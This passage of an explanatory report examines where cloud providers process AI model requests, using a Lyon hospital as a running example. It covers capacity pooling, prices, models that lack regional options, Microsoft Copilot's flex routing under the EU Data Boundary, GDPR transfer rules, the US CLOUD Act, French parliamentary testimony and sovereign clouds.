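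Most of the saving comes from the difference in time zones, and keeping routing inside Europe loses nearly all of that. The nine countries in Microsoft's EU zone share one time zone, as do Amazon's EU regions except Ireland, which is an hour behind. Four European regions that share capacity can cut the servers they need from 480 to 440, but they can't get near 271 because they are all busy at the same time.

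Providers recover much of the loss because only some of their traffic has to stay within a region. During the European morning, a router can send unrestricted requests to Virginia and keep the European machines for requests that can't leave. At night, the same machines can handle American requests. The hospital's EU limit therefore costs the provider little as long as enough other European customers let their requests leave the EU. If they all required the same limit, the provider would have to buy enough machines to cover the European peak.

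The staffing rule assumes that requests arrive independently, that each occupies one server for a time that doesn't depend on the others, and that any server can take any request. Language model inference fits these assumptions only loosely. A GPU processes many requests at once, slows down as it fills, and can hold fewer long requests than short ones. Software agents send requests in bursts, so load varies more than the square root suggests, and small regions need more spare capacity than the rule gives them. Pooling helps less if a burst hits every region at once, perhaps after the release of a new model.

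A large model may also need a whole group of GPUs for a single copy, so a provider might have to buy enough machines for a load of 50 in a region with a load of 4. Within Europe, the extra network time between regions is small enough to ignore. AWS lists typical delays of 5 milliseconds from Zurich to Milan and 29 from Zurich to Spain.

### What customers pay

Amazon says global routing costs about 10 percent less than a geographic profile, though in its more recent table of models it states only that the price is lower for some models. Amazon adds no surcharge to the source region's price for a geographic profile. On Anthropic's platform, US-only processing costs 1.1 times the standard rate for Claude 4.6 and later models. The same multiplier applies to Claude models hosted on Azure in Microsoft's US data zone.

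At the end of 2024, Microsoft charged 10 percent more for a data zone than for worldwide routing, according to *Azure OpenAI Service Deployment Types* (Sanfilippo, 2024). Reserved capacity cost twice as much per hour in a single region as it did worldwide. OpenAI includes data residency in its ChatGPT Enterprise and Education plans at no additional cost, according to its help page.

A premium of about 10 percent is far below what the time-zone calculation would suggest, probably because unrestricted traffic uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The similar figures at Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also look like a commercial convention, and none of the three publishes its costs. Anthropic charges the premium for keeping requests inside the United States, where it has no shortage of suppliers, so the customer seems to be paying for the provider's loss of flexibility in where it runs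 them. For the Lyon vendor, an extra 10 percent on its model bill probably matters much less than whether it can buy the model it wants with a European limit.

### Models that don't come with a border

According to Amazon's AWS table of models by region, the Lyon vendor can call Claude Opus 5.5 from Paris through the EU profile, but it can't keep the request in France, because Amazon doesn't offer that model, or any of its own Nova text models, as an in-region call in Paris. Opus 5 was available in-region in Stockholm and Ireland, but Opus 5.5 isn't available that way anywhere in the EU, so a customer that upgrades has to let its requests be processed across a larger territory.

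Claude Fable 5.1 has no EU profile, so European customers can call it only through global routing, while customers in the United States and Canada have a geographic option. Microsoft's Claude offering had a similar gap in July. InfoQ reported that the models had an endpoint in Sweden but ran as Global Standard, so a request sent to the Swedish endpoint could be processed anywhere.

On September 6, 2026, Hamamoto counted 37 models available in Microsoft's Japan East region with worldwide processing, five with processing in the Asia Pacific data zone, and five with pay-per-use processing inside Japan. Three of the five pay-per-use models in Japan only convert text into numbers for search, which left GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o for writing. Customers who reserved capacity could choose from 15 models in Japan, including GPT-5.4 but not the newer GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6.

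Google's commitments are narrow in a different way. TIMEWELL, Hamamoto's company, found that only eight of 27 entries committed to processing in Japan, and some of those commitments cover only prompts below a certain length. Location can be a problem even in the United States. In a post on Google's developer forum, *US Regions critical (not global endpoint)*, a customer who needed US processing for health records complained that Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 were available only through the global endpoint.

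Scarce hardware is one likely cause, but the evidence for regional GPU shortages is indirect because providers don't publish how full each region is. Microsoft treats a region with no reserved capacity as a common problem in its troubleshooting guide, and it cites capacity as its reason for adding regions to the EU zone without notice. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that OpenAI first offered local storage in the United Arab Emirates and added local GPU processing only later.

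The error messages are ambiguous evidence. A customer may get one because the region's machines are full or because the customer has used up its quota, and Amazon mentions both causes in the same sentence. Missing models are ambiguous too. A provider may leave a model out of Europe because it has too few GPUs there, because too few customers want it, or because the developer prefers to keep the weights in fewer places.

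### Which limits hold the provider

The organization policies restrict the customer's own staff and programs. A developer at the Lyon vendor can't get around a well-written policy by changing a model name. But the policies restrict Amazon only through Amazon's own software, which fills in the region field, checks it against the policy and then routes the request. If that software had a fault, or Amazon changed it, the vendor couldn't tell by looking at its policy.

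For geographic profiles, however, the policies can also alert a vendor to an added region. A vendor's identity policy names every permitted destination, so if Amazon broke its promise and added a region to the EU profile, the permission check for that region would fail and the vendor's calls would start returning errors. This depends on Amazon applying its own check, but it protects against a careless change, which is more likely than a dishonest one. A global profile provides no such warning because "unspecified" already covers every region. Microsoft's zone doesn't provide one either if the customer has blocked only deployment types, because the type's name stays the same when Microsoft adds a country.

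Withholding the weights is a stronger limit, because a site without them can't run the model, whatever the router or the policy allows. Amazon's table lists Claude Mythos 5 in Virginia only, with no cross-region option. Customers can call its successor, Mythos 5.1, from Paris, Tokyo or Cape Town, though only through global routing. The companies that impose such a restriction can also lift it, as they did for Mythos 5.1. An outsider can't verify from the table that the weights are withheld, because it lists what Amazon sells, not where the files are. Withholding the weights also doesn't protect the prompt, since a misrouted request may still deliver the doctor's notes to a site that can't process them.

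Encryption could protect the notes, because a site without the key can't read them. But the keys that customers control today mostly cover storage. Microsoft, for example, lets customers supply their own keys for data held in its databases and storage accounts. The machine that runs the model still has to decrypt the prompt. To limit where that happens, a key service would have to release the key only to a machine that could prove, through attestation, that it was in Europe.

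The strongest limit now on sale is a separate cloud. Amazon's ordinary routing doesn't extend to GovCloud, which it runs for US government work. According to AWS, a GovCloud customer that wants a model available only in the standard regions has to write a program that calls one of those regions directly, so a request crosses only if the customer sends it. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany is also separate. Its customers can run Nova Pro and Nova Lite in-region, but Amazon's table doesn't list Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 there.

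## Data residency promises and the dispute over Microsoft Copilot

Many hospitals already pay for Microsoft 365, the package that contains Word, Outlook and Teams, and can add Microsoft's AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, without going to a specialist vendor. If the doctor in Lyon asks Copilot to draft the discharge letter, the hospital relies on Microsoft's data residency promise for Europe and a few settings on an administration page, rather than choosing a region or writing a routing policy itself. In April 2026 Microsoft added a setting that lets it process prompts outside Europe at busy times, and turned it on for many customers.

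### The EU Data Boundary

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a commitment to store and process customers' data inside the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), according to the company's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* (2025). Lamanna, who runs Microsoft's Copilot business, described the commitment in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) as part of eligible customers' contracts, at no extra charge, and as going beyond what regulation requires.

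From January 2023, the boundary covered customers' own content, such as documents and emails. A year later, Microsoft (2024) extended it to pseudonymized personal data, which appears mostly in automatic system logs. Pseudonymized records replace names with codes that someone with the right additional information can reverse, so they still count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In February 2025, Microsoft (2025) added data from technical support and declared the boundary complete.

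Even so, the commitment has exceptions, which Microsoft lists in documentation that it revises as its services change. Microsoft says that its security teams may move pseudonymized data to any Azure region and that network traffic occasionally takes a path outside Europe. The company may also copy user names and email addresses out of the boundary. The commitment does not cover features in preview, and new AI features often first appear as previews. In *Request for binding confirmation*, Badri (2025) asked Microsoft on behalf of a German company to confirm that no data would leave Europe, including prompts, retrieved documents, logs and telemetry. Given those exceptions, Microsoft could not have confirmed this for the logs.

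Microsoft also keeps a dated record of changes to the documentation. Between April 2024 and April 2026, seven entries added or clarified a way for data to leave, six of them for AI products. Over the same period, Microsoft closed exceptions for older services such as Azure DevOps and SharePoint. The scarcity of GPUs is a likely reason for the difference.

One of the six, from July 3, 2024, covers the "global" deployments that Azure customers can choose for their models. Microsoft's security assistant offered a similar choice. According to Microsoft's *Optional service capabilities that transfer Customer Data or pseudonymized personal data*, administrators could have prompts processed in Europe or anywhere with free GPU capacity. In both products, customers could decline the wider territory at the outset.

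### Flex routing

The exception for Copilot dates from April 3, 2026, as does cloudscout.one's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators. Microsoft says that under flex routing, Copilot's models may run in the United States, Canada or Australia when European demand peaks. These locations suit the European working day because demand in Virginia is low during the morning in Lyon, and when offices on the US east coast open at three in the afternoon Lyon time, it is eleven at night in Sydney.

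Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?*, a post on a blog for administrators, points out that Copilot gathers relevant emails and files and sends them to the model with the user's question. A doctor's request for one discharge letter could therefore send a patient's test results and several colleagues' messages to Toronto.

Stored data stays inside the boundary, except for "limited pseudonymized data," which Microsoft may store abroad for security and operations. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* (2026), from the software reseller schneider.im, criticizes Microsoft for not defining "limited" more precisely.

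Microsoft first announced that the switch would be on for existing customers from April 17, but it partly retreated shortly before that date. Itdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* reported that Microsoft had confirmed to the Dutch site Tweakers that customers would now have to opt in. That report was too broad. An April 13 update from schneider.im says only that the change "might" apply to large companies, education and the public sector. Comments on the Office 365 IT Pros post fit the narrower account. A Dutch administrator had received a second notice, with the switch off, while the blog's author, also in the EU, had not. In June, Microsoft's documentation still gave "on" as the default for newer accounts and referred older customers to whichever notice they had received.

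| Customer in the EU or EFTA | Flex routing if no administrator acts |
|---|---|
| Account created after March 25, 2026 | On |
| Older account with the first notice | On from April 17, 2026 |
| Older account with the second notice, apparently large companies, education and public bodies | Off |
| Account with Multi-Geo, an option for storing data in several countries | No switch, because the EU Data Boundary doesn't cover these customers |

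A large public hospital in Lyon probably belongs in the third row. A six-doctor private practice nearby probably belongs in the second, although its patients' records are just as sensitive and it is less likely to employ anyone who reads Microsoft's notices.

Microsoft said it would honor a change to the flex routing setting "within a week," according to itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, a repost of the first notice. To be sure of keeping prompts in Europe on April 17, an administrator therefore had to turn flex routing off by April 10. The notice was dated April 3, Good Friday, so a practice that closed for Easter had four working days to read it, decide and change the setting.

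A second switch governs Copilot in Microsoft's business software, including the Power Platform tools discussed in Topedia Blog's *Flex routing extends to Power Platform environments* (2026). It is off whenever the main switch is off, and administrators can restrict it separately when the main switch is on.

### Encryption, service and the default

Microsoft argues that flex routing keeps Copilot working when European machines are full. The company encrypts the data in transit and at rest, says that peaks are usually short, and lets administrators refuse flex routing. A hospital that refuses it keeps its requests on European machines, so its doctors may wait longer when demand is high.

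Critics answer that the data must still be readable wherever the model runs, as TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* notes. Their better argument is about the default, which Proton says moves the burden of compliance onto customers, many of whom never check their settings. Proton sells a competing assistant that runs only on European servers, but Office 365 IT Pros, which has no rival product, makes much the same point. European administrators used to assume that Microsoft would leave a feature off if it affected where data went, but now they have to read every notice as a possible compliance problem.

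That post also raises the question of whether Copilot has enough users to fill Microsoft's European machines. Outsiders can't tell, because Microsoft hasn't published the number or length of the peaks. The answer wouldn't settle much, though, because Copilot may share GPUs with the company's other AI services. Even if peaks were rare, the customer would have the same complaint: it bought a service that ran in Europe, but unless someone acted within a fortnight, the service sometimes ran elsewhere.

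### When a prompt abroad is a transfer

Chapter V of the GDPR governs transfers of personal data to a "third country," one outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The regulation doesn't define "transfer," but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out a test in guidelines it finalized in February 2023. Under this test, a transfer occurs when a sender that is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question sends the data, or makes them available, to a separate organization in a third country, even if the GDPR also applies to that organization.

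European customers generally sign with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. When the subsidiary passes a prompt to a data center that its American parent runs, one legal entity gives data to another, and the EDPB treats exchanges within a corporate group as possible transfers. Flex routing to the United States would therefore count as a transfer. If a single company owned the machines in both places, there would be no separate recipient and Chapter V would not apply, but the EDPB warned that the company would still have to protect the data against the risks of foreign law.

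Article 44 sets no minimum duration for a transfer. It covers personal data "undergoing processing," and the regulation's definition of processing includes consulting or using data. A prompt that spends four seconds in the memory of a chip in Virginia therefore counts, even if the provider stores nothing. In its documentation on engineers' remote access, Microsoft likewise describes viewing data inside the boundary from outside it as a transfer under European privacy law, although no data is stored at the viewer's location.

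The short processing time reduces the risk, because someone who wanted the Lyon notes would have only seconds to copy them from a working chip, compared with years to copy them from a disk. A hospital can count this in its favor when it assesses a transfer, but it still has to make the assessment.

### What makes a transfer lawful

The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data to essentially the same standard as the EU. Data can then go there without any special safeguard. Of the three flex routing destinations, Canada has a decision that covers commercial organizations under its federal privacy law, and the United States has one that covers only companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, as Microsoft is. Australia had no decision when Microsoft put it on the list.

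Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the European Economic Area, so it also needs an adequacy decision, which it has. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary includes Switzerland. If Microsoft's Irish company had a separate Swiss company process the Lyon letter in Zurich, the prompt would stay inside that boundary but still be a transfer under the GDPR.

For a country without an adequacy decision, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission drafted to bind the recipient to European standards. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that signing them is not enough. The sender must also check whether the recipient's national law allows it to comply with them, and add protection if it doesn't. In recommendations from 2021, the EDPB considered a cloud provider that needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers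 of access. It could not think of a technical measure that would adequately protect the data. Inference needs readable data, so whether flex routing to Australia is lawful depends on an assessment of Australian surveillance law that few small practices could carry out.

While the framework lasts, customers don't have to do that work for transfers to the United States. The Commission adopted its decision in July 2023, after the Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, over American surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new one. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice. After flex routing began, TechRadar still listed the framework and standard contractual clauses as ways to keep such transfers lawful. If the Court of Justice annulled the decision, transfers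 to American data centers would have the same legal status as transfers to Australian ones.

The GDPR does not require Microsoft to keep European customers' data in Europe, although Itdaily wrote that it does. That is why Lamanna could describe the boundary as going beyond the regulation. Many customers can probably use flex routing lawfully, at least to the United States, but they have to do some paperwork first. Article 13 requires an organization to tell people when it intends to send their data to a third country. If the six-doctor practice has a notice in its waiting room promising that patients' data stay in the EU, that notice became unreliable on April 17, even though no one at the practice had done anything.

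Microsoft's position may be weakest under Article 28 of the GDPR. A processor, meaning a company that handles data on someone else's behalf, may send the data abroad only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires the transfer. Microsoft's standard terms count its product documentation and the customer's configuration among those instructions. That argument is reasonably convincing if an administrator read the notice and left the switch on, but much less so if the administrator never saw the notice, because Microsoft chose the only "configuration". A contract can give such a default legal effect between the parties, but a data protection authority might not accept it as an instruction.

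### Regulators and public bodies

No data protection authority appears to have published a decision on flex routing by early December 2026. The closest public review is a joint assessment of Copilot's privacy risks by a unit of the Dutch justice ministry and SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research. On May 27, De Ranitz (2026) gave Microsoft's account of their reassessment in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*. According to that account, public bodies could continue to use Copilot responsibly, and four risks that the assessors had rated high were now lower or resolved. Two medium risks remained: the accuracy of Copilot's answers and the 18 months for which Microsoft may keep diagnostic data. The account does not mention flex routing, and Dutch public bodies seem to have had it off by default, so a small private customer can learn little from the result.

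An older case, over the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, took more than four years to resolve, even though the Commission had its own legal service and the standing to renegotiate with Microsoft. Crowell & Moring's *Cloud GDPR risks highlighted by European Commission ruling over Microsoft 365 use* (2025) recounts that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, opened its investigation in May 2021. In March 2024 the EDPS found violations, including inadequate safeguards for data leaving Europe, and ordered the Commission to stop transfers to countries without an adequacy decision. It accepted the Commission's fixes in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft had both changed their arrangements, but said that closing the case did not confirm compliance with rules it had not examined.

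### Claude inside Copilot

Copilot can also use Anthropic's Claude models, and the switch for flex routing doesn't control where those run. Microsoft added an exception for them in January 2026. According to Microsoft, if a customer allowed Claude, Anthropic processed the data in the United States, while storage remained in Europe. This applied at all hours, so a hospital that refused flex routing could still send prompts to the United States whenever someone chose Claude.

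Microsoft at first left Claude off by default in Europe when it turned the models on elsewhere in January. In spring it added a second, narrower setting. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice that Claude would be available in those programs from May 4, with processing outside the boundary. A copy of the notice on longform.social lists EU customers among those affected. An administrator who found the main Anthropic setting off in April could therefore have had Claude running in Excel in May.

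On November 5, Lamanna announced that Microsoft would run Copilot's Claude models inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026, and described them as off by default in Europe. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn them on for EU and EFTA customers on December 9 unless an administrator had disabled them. The move improves residency because Europeans who pick Claude will no longer send their prompts to America. However, administrators again have a few weeks to react to a new default.

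The arrangement still doesn't cover the most capable Claude models. Anthropic requires data retention for models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so it stores the data itself. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Topedia Blog, Microsoft's customer agreement, including its data protection terms, doesn't apply to that data. These models are off by default. If an administrator enables one, a doctor who uses it in Word relies on Anthropic's promises instead of Microsoft's, even though the doctor is still working in the same Word window.

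### Processing inside one country

Some customers want a smaller territory than Europe. Microsoft already sold an add-on for keeping Copilot data in one country, but the contract terms Microsoft cites for it concern data at rest. In late 2025 Microsoft announced in-country processing as well, starting with Australia, the United Kingdom, India and Japan, with eleven more countries to follow in 2026. The eleven include Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland but not France, so the hospital in Lyon can't buy in-country processing.

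Microsoft offers to process Copilot interactions in the country "under normal operations," but the announcement doesn't define the phrase. An earthquake that closes a data center would surely not be normal, but GPU shortages at peak hours happen often enough to count as normal, and Microsoft created flex routing to handle them. A German hospital should ask for the definition in writing, and ask where its prompts would go when operations aren't normal. A footnote also limits the offer to models that Microsoft hosts on its Azure OpenAI service, which excludes Claude.

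Microsoft also sells options that depend less on its promises about routing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reported in October that the company was rolling out oversight by European partners when its engineers need access, and was making Foundry Local, its software for running models locally, available on customers' own hardware. The oversight addresses remote access, which routing rules do not cover. If the hospital ran a model on its own server, its staff could test whether the model works locally by disconnecting the network cable and checking that it still responds.

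### A breach that nobody sees

If the hospital's administrator selects "Do not allow flex routing," Microsoft's wording is stronger than in its in-country offer. Microsoft states that inference will stay inside the EU Data Boundary, a published list of countries, "even during periods of peak demand." If a prompt ran in Toronto a month later and the hospital could prove it, the hospital would have a good claim for breach of contract.

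It could also invoke the GDPR. Under Article 28, a processor that breaks the regulation by deciding for itself how to use the data is held responsible as if it were the customer. Unlawful transfers can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of Microsoft's size, the 4 percent limit is a serious deterrent.

The hospital would struggle to get the proof. Microsoft's guide to the setting explains how to turn flex routing on and off but describes no report of the requests that left Europe. If a software fault caused the system to ignore the switch, the service would still look normal from Lyon. Even a perfect log might not settle the matter in the first week after a change, because a prompt that ran abroad on the fifth day could fall within the time Microsoft allows itself to apply the change. Without its own log, the hospital would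 have to use whatever audit rights its contract gives it, and it would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

Customers have been much better at catching changes to Microsoft's promise than at checking where their prompts are processed. Administrators and bloggers noticed flex routing within days, compared the two notices, and apparently helped persuade Microsoft to partly back down before the feature started. They relied entirely on what Microsoft had announced, and there is no public report of a customer discovering flex routing by tracing a prompt to another continent.

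## Which country's law reaches a routed request

Server location is only one of several factors that determine which country's law applies to a request. Even if Amazon and Microsoft kept every residency promise and the Lyon notes never left Europe, an American prosecutor could still demand a copy, because the relevant US statute depends on who controls the data. If the notes were processed in Virginia, French regulators could still investigate the hospital.

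### One letter, three routes

Three versions of the Lyon request differ only in the data center, which is in Paris, Ireland or Virginia. In all three, the hospital is a French public body, and its American software vendor buys the model through Amazon Bedrock.

| Power | Model runs in Paris | Model runs in Ireland | Model runs in Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's data protection authority investigates the hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
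| A French judge orders the hospital to produce the letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police search the data center | French police | Irish police | American police |
| An American warrant obliges Amazon to hand over copies it has kept | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An American judge orders live interception at the machine | No | No | Yes |
| The GDPR applies | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so do its transfer rules |
| The EU AI Act applies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

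The CNIL, France's data protection authority, can order the hospital to stop using the tool, no matter where the model ran. A French judge can order the hospital to produce the finished letter, which is in its own files. If Amazon itself is under investigation, the authority in Luxembourg normally leads, because Amazon has its European headquarters there. The Irish authority leads for Microsoft and most other large technology companies, according to *Dépendances numériques*, Theatrum Belli's summary of a French parliamentary report. A Copilot customer in Lyon may therefore depend on a regulator in Dublin even if every prompt runs in Paris.

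Police powers to search a data center do depend on where the server is. Irish police with a warrant could search the Irish data center, but they would find machines serving thousands of customers and probably no trace of the letter.

French health law also depends partly on where the server is. Companies that host patient records for a hospital need a certificate, and since May 2026 every certified host has had to store the records in the European Economic Area, which includes Ireland but not Virginia. But the rule concerns storage, and it isn't clear whether a prompt held in a chip's memory for four seconds counts as hosted.

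Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has also let authorities in one member state order a cloud provider that serves the EU to produce stored data, wherever the provider keeps it, normally within ten days. A judge must issue or approve any order for the content of messages. The regulation covers only services for which storage is a defining component, such as Microsoft 365. A bare interface to a model may not qualify, so French investigators could have a weaker claim to a prompt sent to Bedrock than to the same sentence in a Word file.

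### The CLOUD Act

The US CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin for a customer. US investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, but Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the warrant did not extend to data abroad. Congress passed the act in March 2018 while the dispute was before the Supreme Court, which then dismissed the case because the new law had settled the question.

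The provision that Congress added to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control," whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) explain in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that this phrase replaces location as the test. The provision applies to communication services and "remote computing" services, which include those that sell computer processing to the public over a network, as Bedrock appears to do.

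Congress did not define "control." In other kinds of litigation, some American courts have asked whether a company has the legal right to obtain documents, and others whether it can obtain them in practice. The practical test is harder on cloud companies, because a parent whose engineers can log in to a subsidiary's machines would meet it even without a legal right to the documents. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, describes the Act as covering every company incorporated in the United States, all the companies it controls, and the American subsidiaries of foreign groups.

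The Act does not give American agencies open access to foreign data. In practice, investigators need a warrant to read the content of a customer's files, which means showing a judge probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. They can get less sensitive records, such as a subscriber's name, under a lower legal standard.

The Act also lets providers object, but this does little for the Lyon hospital. Within 14 days, a provider may ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand if it believes that the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act. The United Kingdom and Australia have one, but France doesn't. For French data, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which American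 judges weigh both countries' interests and consider whether investigators could get the evidence another way.

The provider may then face penalties in both the US and the EU. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A provider that refuses an American order risks contempt of court, but if it complies, it may have to defend the disclosure before a European regulator.

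American intelligence agencies use a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets them require US providers to help monitor foreigners abroad. A court reviews the program as a whole but does not approve each target. Executive Order 12333 governs the agencies' own collection and does not let them compel companies, although a French Senate document groups it with FISA and the CLOUD Act as laws that compel providers to disclose data.

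### Testimony in Paris

On June 10, 2025, two Microsoft France executives appeared before a Senate committee investigating public procurement. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the exchange that made news concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body that supplies schools and town halls.

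According to the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, a summary of the committee's report, the committee asked Carniaux to guarantee that data on French citizens hosted by Microsoft would never go to foreign authorities without French authorities' agreement. He answered, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I cannot guarantee it"). Microsoft also promised to resist requests it considered unfounded, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*.

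Carniaux was describing a legal possibility, and his answer is not evidence that Microsoft had ever disclosed such data. His counterparts at other American providers could hardly have answered differently under oath. The committee nevertheless concluded that Microsoft France could not guarantee the sovereignty of the data it hosts.

In May 2026, representatives of three American providers testified under oath before the French National Assembly, at a hearing chaired by Philippe Latombe, who had challenged the EU-US data framework in court. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, though she mentioned one case involving a private company in the previous three years. Arnaud David of AWS said that Amazon had never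 given the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States.

Cyrielle Chatelain, the committee's rapporteur, asked what the companies would do if an American judge upheld a demand after every appeal. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said that the company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. It receives about 15,000 requests a year in France and answers about 80 percent of them. De Bilbao and David repeatedly cited their companies' records and technical safeguards. Chatelain said she had not received a yes or no answer and interpreted that as a yes.

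Latombe doubted the exact counts because federal agencies can require companies to keep their demands secret. Google said American law let it publish only a range, 0 to 500, for FISA requests. David said Amazon's count included secret requests. Nobody outside the companies can check either statement, but the testimony suggests that disclosures under the CLOUD Act are rare for European business customers. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence demands.

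### What is left to hand over

If Amazon runs the Lyon request and keeps no copy, a warrant served the next morning can't produce the prompt. It would probably produce an account name, a time, the size of the request and the region that handled it. Even that record can be sensitive for a hospital, though it doesn't contain a diagnosis.

Before they have a warrant, American investigators can also ask a provider to preserve evidence. Under the U.S. Code, the provider must keep records already "in its possession" for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. A slide from a 2001 conference talk, USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, says that such requests don't apply to future records. An agent who sends a request on Tuesday could therefore make Amazon keep prompts it had copied on Monday to detect abuse, but could not use the request to make Amazon start saving Wednesday's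 prompts.

To collect future prompts, investigators would need a wiretap order or a directive under FISA. The server's location matters more here, because the CLOUD Act extended only the chapter on stored communications to data abroad. In criminal cases, American judges' power to order live interception still depends largely on where the interception takes place. Routing the Lyon notes to Virginia therefore gives American police a power to intercept them that they would lack if the notes stayed in Ireland.

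David argued that a company can disclose only what it can technically access, and that Amazon's Nitro hardware keeps its staff out of customers' data. That is a serious defense when customers run their own software on Amazon's virtual machines. In a managed model service, however, Amazon supplies the software that decrypts and processes the prompt. Its engineers may have no way to read the notes today, but Amazon could presumably change the software. American courts have not settled whether they could order such a change. In 2016 the FBI sought an order requiring Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone, then dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

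De Bilbao named a stronger barrier, which combines encryption keys held in the customer's own vault with confidential computing, where the processor keeps data encrypted in memory so the operator cannot read it. If this works as intended, even a provider willing to hand over data could not supply it in readable form.

Preventing retention therefore protects the hospital from an American warrant more than choosing a region does. Customers who want the strongest Claude models do not have that option, because retention is mandatory for those models.

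### Sovereign clouds

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to customers worried about demands from foreign governments. These services differ in who owns and runs them. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026. In France, local companies own and run clouds built on American technology. The defense group Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Other European companies, such as Scaleway, own and run the services they sell.

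| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS and Bleu | European provider such as Scaleway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Amazon | Thales; Orange and Capgemini | A European group |
| Daily operations | Amazon staff in the EU | The French operator's staff | The provider's staff |
| Core software | Amazon's | Google's; Microsoft's | The provider's own and open-source |
| American warrant served on the US company | May succeed, depending on "control" | Unlikely to produce customer data | No US parent to serve |
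| Effect of losing American updates | Amazon says the cloud would keep running | Cloud could run for a time on aging software | Smaller, though the chips are usually American |

At the Assembly hearing, Julien Lépine of AWS called Amazon's European cloud physically and operationally separate from its other infrastructure. He said that only European staff handle building access, technical support and customer service, and that the cloud could operate even if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored article by Amazon's chief technologist for the service, also argues that the service is operationally independent.

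These measures address routing and foreign staff, but Amazon still owns the company, so a legal dispute would be about whether Amazon controls the data. A prosecutor could argue that a parent can direct its subsidiary and must therefore obtain the data. Amazon could answer that its American employees have no technical access and that the subsidiary's managers must obey European law. No American court has published a ruling on this arrangement. A hospital that buys the service gets a better argument in court and fewer people who could copy its data, but it can't be certain that a court would accept the argument.

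Google has a non-voting observer on the board of S3NS, and Thales makes the decisions. De Bilbao said that Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's services have no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. An American warrant served on Google or Microsoft would reach a software supplier that holds none of the hospital's data. This arrangement changes the legal position much more than a new data center or a European support team would.

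The French security agency, Anssi, tests such offers under a qualification called SecNumCloud, which excludes providers under American ownership. S3NS obtained it in December 2025, after about five years of work, for infrastructure, platform and container services but not for ready-made software such as office suites. The qualification lasts three years. A French ministry that buys commercial cloud services for sensitive data must choose a qualified offer.

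The Senate committee still objected to Bleu, arguing that a French cloud built on American technology prolongs the dependence and leaves the customer exposed if the supplier cuts off access. This objection concerns continuity of service, whereas the CLOUD Act concerns secrecy. An American supplier that stopped sending security updates would learn nothing about the patients in Lyon, but the hospital could lose a tool its doctors use every day. The same risk applies to models, because a developer that supplies a copy of its weights to a sovereign cloud can decline to supply the next version.

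A European-owned provider has no American parent company, but other countries may still have a legal claim to its data. In 2024, Canadian police ordered the French provider OVHcloud to produce customer data stored on servers in France, Britain and Australia, and an Ontario judge upheld the order in 2025. OVHcloud does business in Canada, so the police had a company to serve with the order. A European provider that expands abroad can therefore face the same problem as an American one, on a smaller scale.

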